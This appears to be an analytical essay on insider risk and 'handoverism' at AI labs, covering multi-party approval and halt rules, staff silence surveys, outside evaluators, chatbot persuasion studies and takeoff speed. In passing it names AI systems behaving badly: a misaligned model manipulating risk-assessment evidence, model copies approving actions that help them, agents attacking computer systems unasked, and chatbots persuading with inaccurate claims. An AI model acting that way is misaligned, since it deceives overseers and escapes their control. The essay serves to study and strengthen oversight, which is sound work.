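| Who must consent | Chance of a willing group at p = 5% | At p = 10% | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Two people, ρ = 0 | 0.25% | 1% | 0.75 |
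| Two people, ρ = 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2 |

If one in twenty insiders is a sympathiser and colleagues' views are unrelated, requiring a second person's approval makes the danger 20 times smaller. If the correlation between colleagues' views is 0.3, it makes the danger only three times smaller, because a sympathiser then has about a one in three chance of being paired with another. This could happen without a conspiracy if a third of the people in 15% of teams were sympathisers, nobody in the other teams was, and both approvers always came from the same team.

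The last column shows how multi-party control changes insiders' leverage. If the share of sympathisers doubles from 5% to 10%, the risk rises by 5 points when one person can act alone. Requiring two people to act together reduces that effect by 85% if their views are unrelated, but only by about 60% if their views have a correlation of 0.3. One person with unusual views therefore loses most of their influence, while workplace culture matters more, because it affects both how many sympathisers there are and whether they work together.

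Extra approvers add less protection when they come from the same team. With three approvers whose views are unrelated, the chance that all are sympathisers is 1 in 8,000. If all three come from one team in the company just described, it is about 1 in 180. A company would usually do better to take its second approver from another department than to add a third from the same one. The company also has to assign approvers itself. With 2,000 employees it would have 100 sympathisers, who could easily pair up if people chose their own partners.

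Nobody seems to have measured this correlation at an AI company. Teslo describes the people building frontier AI as a small, very homogeneous group, and quotes Tao Lin of Anthropic saying, "We live in a bubble." But Lin was explaining why he would never meet the people his work angers, which shows distance from the public rather than agreement among colleagues. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relays second-hand accounts of Anthropic staff disagreeing about how hard it will be to give AI good aims. People who disagree about that could still share an attitude to replacement, so the correlation could be anywhere from slight to very high.

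### Why stopping should need only one person

Requiring two people's consent is a bad idea when the action is a halt, because either of them can block it. If 5% of insiders are sympathisers and one randomly chosen insider decides whether to stop a dangerous system, there is a 5% chance that a sympathiser can block the halt. If two must agree, the chance that at least one is a sympathiser is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A control meant to make insiders less dangerous therefore nearly doubles the chance that a sympathiser can keep the system running.

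| Rule for ordering a halt | Chance that sympathisers can block it, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5% | 5% |
| Two people must agree | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Either of two people can order it | 0.25% | 1.7% |

Giving an AI system more power should require several people's approval, but any one of several people should be able to stop it. Minuteman crews had a version of this arrangement. A company could apply it by requiring several approvals to copy weights, widen a system's access or switch off a monitor, while letting any of several trained people pause the system. Restarting it should also require several approvals, because otherwise a sympathiser could undo the pause alone.

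Letting any one of several people pause a system would lead to more false alarms. If each of two people had a 1% chance per year of stopping a safe system by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 2%, and it would rise with each person added. A malicious employee could also use a pause to do damage, especially if hospitals or banks relied on the system. But a pause is easy to undo, unlike a leak of the weights or a deletion, so deleting a model should require several people too.

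A rule about who may give the order is useless if nobody can carry it out. thezvi complains that Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer ensures that the company keeps the physical ability to pause or restrict its models, and worries that it might not be prepared to do so. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but being allowed to pause is different from having practised it.

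Letting one person stop a system also increases one kind of insider leverage, because an engineer who fears replacement could halt a system that all their colleagues want to keep running. A successionist would see this as sabotaging something valuable. For anyone trying to prevent catastrophe, it is an advantage, provided that staff who disagree with their colleagues are willing to use the power.

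### Whether colleagues will object

The figures so far hold only if everyone who is not a sympathiser refuses to approve a dangerous action, but real colleagues may approve one because they are busy, trusting or afraid. If they approve one in ten requests they should refuse, the chance that a randomly chosen pair lets a sympathiser's request through rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%, even if the pair's views are unrelated. If they approve half, it rises to 2.6%, which is higher than with a 0.3 correlation. A company with very few successionists could therefore still have a weak control because its other employees approve whatever they receive.

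*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of many AI workers' pay.

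The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds. The question covered worries about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure includes people who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration. Someone who stayed quiet once may have spoken up twenty other times. "AI workers" also covers many more people than those with access to frontier weights. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by the AI vendor Writer in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour. Those employees used AI rather than built it, and feeling unsafe in general is different from having held back at least once, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether builders are more timid than other people.

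Few of the silent workers can have been successionists, since 72% of the people in the Movchan survey said they would personally support a pause on AI capability. Neither their silence nor their worry is new. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that described significant concern about safety among staff at leading labs. The workers in these accounts would probably want to stop a dangerous system but might not say so in front of their boss.

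This is a serious problem for a control that lets an action go ahead unless somebody objects, such as a meeting where the chair asks for concerns and takes silence as agreement. It is less serious if two people must actively sign, because someone who can't face an argument can just not sign. But refusing a colleague face to face is awkward, and people who keep quiet in meetings may well sign to avoid trouble. Companies can make refusal easier by choosing approvers who don't work for the person asking, keeping their identities private, and treating occasional refusals as normal.

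People also have to notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking secret or sensitive material out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest, which is a good reason to give staff a simple way to report suspicions. In most cases, though, nobody had noticed anything, or at least nobody said so afterwards.

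Secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to unredacted reports on the risks of its models. The company now promises those reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change reduces the number of people who can leak the information, but also the number who can spot a mistake in it. RAND's limits on access to the weights involve the same tradeoff, although copying weights is dangerous enough that the limits are probably worth it.

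### Who can change the rules

Multi-party control binds employees because executives enforce it, but executives may also be able to waive it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board must also approve any change to the policy.

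An executive who wanted replacement would therefore need at least one other senior person to go along, and more than one to rewrite the policy. This is a form of multi-party control, but the very few people involved know each other well and have similar financial interests, so their views are likely to be more closely correlated than those of two engineers the company picks at random.

thezvi's criticism is that the company can revise its promises and also judges whether its own arguments for safety are strong, so outsiders have to trust it. He wants the board and the trust to approve every substantial increase in capability, and he would like technical staff to have a veto as well. A staff veto would bring in people with different views and a close knowledge of the systems. It would also put them under pressure. By thezvi's account, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky sees an advantage in risk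 reports that can't block a release, because their writers can be more honest when less depends on the result. The same could happen to a staff veto, with engineers finding reasons not to use it just before a launch.

Formal controls can also fail when most of the staff oppose them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees weren't trying to help an AI escape, and many had ordinary reasons for wanting him back, including the value of their shares.

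### What a signature does not cover

A company can require two signatures only for actions it has thought to list. RAND's 2024 recommendations focus on preventing the theft or copying of weights, and deliberately exclude most other ways a system could go wrong. A later RAND report covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Employees who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them.

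The bigger omission is steering, because leaders can give a risky project more computing power, or an AI more freedom, without breaking any rule. Anthropic's planned logs would cover some of this, since the company intends to have AI check them for training that departs from its constitution, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. That would help against someone who secretly gave a model different aims, but not against leaders who openly changed the constitution.

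AI may also take over the jobs of the people whose consent is supposed to matter. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, so soldiers and officials could stop them by refusing. If AI systems can do that work, a small group may no longer need anyone's cooperation. The paper warns especially about AI that is loyal, perhaps secretly, to a company's or country's leaders. It is about humans who want power for themselves, but a successionist executive would benefit in the same way from having few employees left to refuse.

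Replacing human approvers with AI would not automatically restore the check. Two copies of the same model will usually give the same answer, so a second approval adds almost nothing. If the model is misaligned, both copies may approve an action that helps it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may end up doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence.

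A well-trained AI might refuse dangerous requests more reliably than a nervous employee, because it has no shares or career to lose. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems not to help with coups and having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Using models from different developers would probably make their decisions less correlated, though perhaps not by much if the models learned from similar data. Until someone can check an AI's loyalties with confidence, it seems unwise to let AI approvals replace human ones for the most dangerous actions.

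### Bringing in outsiders

Outsiders can help with most of these problems because they don't owe their jobs to the executives they watch. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

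Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank regulator can order a bank to change its behaviour. Evaluators can find a problem and make it public, but the announced terms don't require their consent for anything. They are therefore a stronger check on steering, which takes months and leaves traces, than on a sudden act of sabotage.

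They may also be less independent than they seem, even with separate employers, because AI safety is a small field. Anthropic's policy on outside reviews of its risk reports excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, in a relationship with or living with someone who works there. Most other industries would have little need for the rule about housemates. Such rules can remove obvious conflicts of interest, but a reviewer and an employee can still share a view of humanity's future.

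Whistleblower protection is meant for employees who have seen something and are afraid to report it. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports about breaches of its policy, provide more than one recipient for them, and protect the people who make them. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy doesn't promise the same for reports about the chief executive. In March 2026 Anthropic published a new procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which may suit people who are unsure or nervous. California's 2025 AI safety law forbids developers to punish employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An engineer whose job doesn't involve those risks may have to rely on more general laws.

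These protections address some of the fears in the Movchan survey better than others. Companies can stop threatening people's equity, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it dropped exit terms that had put former employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Anthropic has promised not to use contracts that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Blacklisting is much harder to prevent, because a company rarely has to explain why it didn't interview someone.

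A government could go further and require its own consent for the most dangerous actions. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. thezvi doesn't trust the companies to judge themselves, but concedes a strong objection to letting a government veto any release, since it might use that power to make a company obey it on unrelated matters. Limiting the veto to a short list of actions, with a right of appeal, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

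A second approver is a stronger check when they share fewer assumptions with the engineers, and an official would probably share fewer than a colleague from the next team. But officials answer to elected politicians, so if voters did not mind replacement by AI, the official would have less reason to refuse, and the control meant to contain the insiders would be weaker.

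## How insiders and the public change each other's views

An official who must approve a dangerous action will pay attention to voters, but the voters may have gotten some of their opinions from the AI companies the official is meant to check. The insider argument and the reply to it both treat the two groups' attitudes as independent. If one group can change the other's views, measuring each group alone understates that group's importance.

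### Following a leader

Few people have time to study AI policy, so most borrow their positions from someone they trust. Political scientists call a signal from a prominent person about what to think an elite cue. John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes a person's mind only if they notice it and then accept it:

P(change) = P(notice) × P(accept, if noticed)

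People who follow politics closely notice more messages, but they are also quicker to recognise and reject one from the other side. As an invented example, suppose 10% of inattentive voters notice a message and 60% of those accept it. Among moderately attentive voters, 50% notice it and 40% of those accept it, and among very attentive voters, 90% notice it and 10% of those accept it. The shares who change their minds are then 6%, 20% and 9%, so moderately attentive voters are the most likely to be persuaded.

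When leaders of every party agree, attentive people have no reason to reject the message, and their opinions move furthest toward it. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, leaders of both American parties supported the war, and attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than inattentive people did. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still backed it.

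AI executives are prominent, but people also need to trust someone before they adopt that person's views. Voters who say they would be less likely to back a candidate with AI super PAC money will probably not take their view of humanity's future from an AI company's chief executive. A party leader would be much more persuasive. If a popular president told supporters that AI rule was America's destiny, many of them might come to agree, and many of the president's opponents would oppose it more strongly. By late 2026 no leader of either party had done this.

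### What chatbots can do

The companies can also reach people through their products. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether such conversations change minds. In it, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, from small open models to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical setup moved them 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most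 persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained among participants who had talked to GPT-4o.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or claims that looked like facts. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to the persuasive effect.

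Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) studied candidates as well as policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the rise remained a month later. This is small, but political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one point. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, probably because few people have a lifelong loyalty to a side on psychedelics.

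The 2026 experiments compared AI with people who were good at arguing:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it reply as briefly and slowly as a person. It had won by supplying more material, not through unusual insight into the reader.

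None of this is evidence that a chatbot can make people accept replacement by AI. The experiments changed votes and policy views, but no participant had to reconsider whether humans should go on running the world. For the first part of the 2025 study, the researchers deliberately chose issues with moderate public support so that opinions could shift. They also doubt that people would sit through long, demanding political conversations unpaid. A case for replacement can also draw on few facts, since it depends mostly on what a person values.

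The Blue Rose Research poll about AI utopias gives a rough idea of how the public would respond to the case for replacement by AI. Teslo reports that 68% of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would push a button that stopped AI from advancing. A nine-minute conversation with a chatbot that cites many statistics is much more persuasive than a survey question, but these respondents start a long way from acceptance.

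Resignation may be easier to spread than approval. Whether anyone can stop AI is partly a question of fact, about chips, rival countries and the record of past treaties, and an AI could produce dozens of relevant claims about it in one conversation. Afterwards, a person could still hate the idea of handover but no longer see any point in resisting it. No experiment described here tested this, and doing so seems more useful than testing voting intentions again.

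People's suspicion of the chatbot would limit the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and did worse when they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot that argued for rule by AI would have an obvious conflict of interest. Campaigners against AI could build persuasive chatbots too. In the 2025 study, extra training raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o.

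Companies and journalists may also make people more willing to defer to AI, in a subtler way, by describing it as though it were human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", and the rest got the same text without such language. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans risk losing control, whether AI will replace workers, or whether AI is good for society. The study tested only a single sitting, though, and years of exposure might still have an effect.

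Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, though the result on testing is less certain because the questions about it were different before and after. The evidence was too weak to show whether they had changed their views on losing control of AI, which is the question that matters most for replacement.

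### When insiders provoke resistance

Insiders' words can also turn people against them. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Twelve years earlier, in a tweet quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he had written that he hoped humans were *not* just a bootloader. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the new post as recasting his old warning and notes that he is still concerned about safety.

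Torres (2026) says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took a post by Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it revealed Musk's real aim. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, publicly asked two other technology figures whether they agreed with him.

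Ordinary people's reaction is much less clear. Torres is a committed opponent of these ideas and chose which replies to quote. Musk's post had 5.61 million views and about 20,000 likes, while Marcus's reply had about 31,000 views and 499 likes. Neither likes from Musk's followers nor replies from people who write about AI for a living are a good measure of what the country thinks. The post certainly gave opponents of replacement a quotation from one of the most famous people in the industry.

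The argument over "handoverism" the following month reached further into politics. The word means support for handover and came out of the AI safety world. In *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) traces its spread from Scott Alexander's essay in October to Teslo's on 11 November, and then to a post in which the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the term. Teslo guessed that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs held some version of the view, and that the share was higher among people in core roles inside the labs.

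Dean Ball had meanwhile given a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree because they think it is inevitable rather than good. On 18 November, OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

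A week later this had become a dispute between companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a handover of society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

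Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

None of these executives would defend handover, which matters more for public opinion than who was right about Amodei. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, also rejected it, saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On Zaller's account, attentive people of every party should move against an idea when all the prominent people they hear from reject it. That could change if one party supported handover and the other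 opposed it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is different because he was raising an alarm and had not spoken in favour of replacement. Coxon, a fairly junior researcher aged 27, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

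Philip Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that other people had made the same claims as Coxon for years. He suggests that Coxon's post may have been the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI. He also thinks the industry has taught people to defer to it, so journalists assumed that anyone who builds AI must know whether it will kill us. If so, even the alarm was an elite cue, because people who dislike AI companies still took an AI company's researcher as the authority on how dangerous its products were. They might also believe a researcher who told them that nobody could stop AI.

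The attention was enormous, but a matching change in opinion is hard to find. Quinnipiac found that expectations of harm in daily life had hardly changed since March, but this is a poor test of Coxon's effect because a person can fear extinction and still find a chatbot useful. He may also have changed how much people cared about the risk rather than what they thought of it, and that is the change most likely to worry a politician.

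### What the public does to insiders

Public disapproval can make it harder for a company to hire. In 2019 CNBC reported, citing former recruiters, that after a series of scandals the share of software engineers who accepted offers from Facebook's product teams had fallen from nearly 90% in late 2016 to almost 50%. Facebook disputed the figures. A similar drop would matter to a frontier AI company, but the pay and the feeling of working on something historic might persuade many candidates to join despite public disapproval.

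But disapproval may drive away the people a worried public should want inside the labs. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 engineers would take a job at a lab and 50 of them are successionists. If hostility to AI deters 30% of the other 950 and none of the successionists, 665 of the others remain and the successionists' share rises from 5% to 7%. The staff would also think more alike, which would weaken any rule that requires a colleague's consent.

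Public disapproval can influence insiders through their social standing only if they encounter it, and Tao Lin's comment about living in a bubble suggests that some rarely do. Inside the bubble, status may depend on disagreeing with the public. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who wrote that betting on the future of machines had been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it. If Kulveit is right that successionism relieves the strain of building something dangerous, public anger might make the belief more attractive by adding to that strain. The anger could just as easily persuade someone to resign, and nobody appears to have measured which happens more often.

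Companies respond to political pressure more visibly than individuals do. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding the backlash. Anthropic had a particular reason to care about its reputation in November, since it went public the week before Amodei's denial. His position was not new, so the timing doesn't show that he adopted it for investors or voters, but it helps explain why executives suddenly wanted to be heard on the subject.

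Public pressure may change what insiders say more than what they build. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as commercial and political positioning while developing much the same products as everyone else. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. That pressure could make matters worse in one respect if insiders learn to deny a view they still hold. Voters would relax, and the view would go on influencing decisions without anyone being able to challenge it.

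The public could have its largest effect on insiders who are resigned. Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. Dean Ball's description of the consensus suggests that many insiders may be resigned. A government that looked willing to act could change their minds. Insiders who call the outcome inevitable can also discourage the public from resisting, and when the public doesn't resist, the insiders see their prediction confirmed.

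### Whose influence to count

The earlier comparison measured what a realistic shift in each group's views would do to the risk of catastrophe, as if the other group stayed the same. To include the insiders' effect on the public, add a term:

T = I + k × P

*I* is the extra risk from insiders' own actions if they become more accepting of replacement by AI, and *P* is the extra risk from a realistic shift towards acceptance among the public. *k* is the fraction of that public shift that insiders cause, and it is negative if they push the public away from acceptance.

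In the invented scenario where progress takes years and everyone can watch, *I* was 0.2 percentage points and *P* was 1. If insiders cause a quarter of the public's shift, 0.25 points of the public's effect should be credited to insiders, which brings them to 0.45 and leaves the public with 0.75. The public still matters more, but someone who wanted to reduce the risk would have more reason to start with the insiders. If insiders' successionism instead provokes a backlash a fifth as large as the public's realistic shift, *k* is −0.2 and the backlash exactly cancels the insiders' direct effect. With any stronger backlash, openly successionist insiders would make catastrophe slightly less likely.

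The public's influence on insiders should be counted the same way, but it changes these totals less. Even if every insider who came to accept replacement got the idea from the public, only 0.2 points would move to the public's total.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that *k* is negative when insiders openly praise replacement or handover, so the backlash offers some protection against a founder who publicly supports them. That evidence comes mostly from the reactions of commentators, executives and politicians. *k* may be positive when insiders say that AI rule is coming whether anyone likes it or not, because accepting that message only requires people to give up. For an insider who says nothing, *k* is zero, so the backlash offers no protection against an engineer who secretly plans to release a system from human control.

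## Which group decides under fast or slow takeoff and different governance

A public backlash protects nobody if it comes after the last chance to act. The final premise of the reply is that the routes to catastrophe that run through public decisions are likely enough to outweigh the rest. Whether a route runs through public decisions depends largely on time. Voters can change the outcome directly only if:

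S + A < D

S is how long the process runs before the public can see it, A is how long a political response then takes, and D is how long the process runs before nobody can stop it. D may end well before the catastrophe, because people could live for years after losing the power to stop the process.

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI will pass beyond human control in four months, the company hides its progress for the first two, and Congress then needs a year to pass a law. The law would come ten months too late. But if a law already lets the president shut the project down, and the president takes a week to decide, the shutdown could come about seven weeks before control is lost. Public opinion could therefore affect the outcome, perhaps decisively, only if that law already exists, even though the AI develops at the same speed either way.

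Politics is usually slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. California took a year to replace a vetoed AI safety bill with a milder one. Americans will not elect another Congress or president until November 2028, so until then voters can influence only politicians already thinking about that election.

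### How fast AI was moving in late 2026

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The start date also matters, because an early start leaves less time to prepare.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet.

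Between August and October, METR evaluators spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026; summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Results on these tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

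That estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply changed its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress a great deal. A company with such an AI would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. In his model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4%.

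Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November, their full model gives a median of February 2027. The rough agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from the same recent burst of progress and would all be wrong if it faded. The group's record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised that to about 75%.

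By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) then reported that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which the October report also found in places. Or the situation may have changed in the few weeks after that report.

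The two companies' results can both be right, because a lab can speed up while its rival does not. The danger of a fast takeoff depends more on the fastest lab than on the average, so Google's finding is only modestly reassuring. But doubling the pace of research is still far from a takeoff that lasts weeks. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues cite, reaching superintelligence takes about a year, but only if better software can drive the acceleration without more hardware.

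Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco talk about full recursive self-improvement as perhaps a few months away. She warns that being close to a technology doesn't make someone very good at predicting its effect on society.

### What outsiders could see

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access but had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Outsiders therefore learned that progress had sped up but could not check most of the reasons for thinking so.

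*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but a legislator who read it would not guess how close the company was to two. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches some of its strictest recommendations to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

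METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company that invites evaluators can reach its own warning threshold before outsiders know, S could easily be several months at a company that wants to hide its progress.

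### Five scenarios

The speed of AI, the secrecy around it and the form of government can combine in many ways. These five scenarios differ most in who could stop the process:

| Scenario | Moments when humans could still stop it | Who controls those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff inside one secretive company | Letting AI run the research; reacting to warning signs; giving the system outside access | Executives, researchers, security staff |
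| Secret government project | Approving the project; choosing who runs it; giving the system military or administrative power | The head of government, senior officials, perhaps a few legislators |
| Slow replacement across society | Thousands of separate decisions to give AI work, money and authority | Employers, customers, officials, voters |
| Widely available open-weight models | Publishing the weights; afterwards, only defending against misuse | The developer and its government, then everyone who runs a computer network |
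| Verified international agreement | Signing, inspecting, responding to violations, renewing | Governments, legislatures, inspectors |

They can overlap. A government might take over a company halfway through a takeoff, or a treaty might slow the replacement of workers.

### Inside one company

The best time to stop a fast takeoff is before an AI company lets AI run its research, while its staff still understand what each new model changes. Later, they may depend on AI-written summaries of work they can no longer follow.

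Successionism could do harm here without anyone committing sabotage or breaking a rule. When a test gives an ambiguous warning, an executive who doesn't much mind replacement will more readily dismiss it as a false alarm. An engineer resigned to replacement may think that stopping is pointless because a rival will build the same system anyway.

Insiders who worry about the danger have just as much influence. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The delay was short, but no American law had required it, and Anthropic didn't need a vote in Congress to make it.

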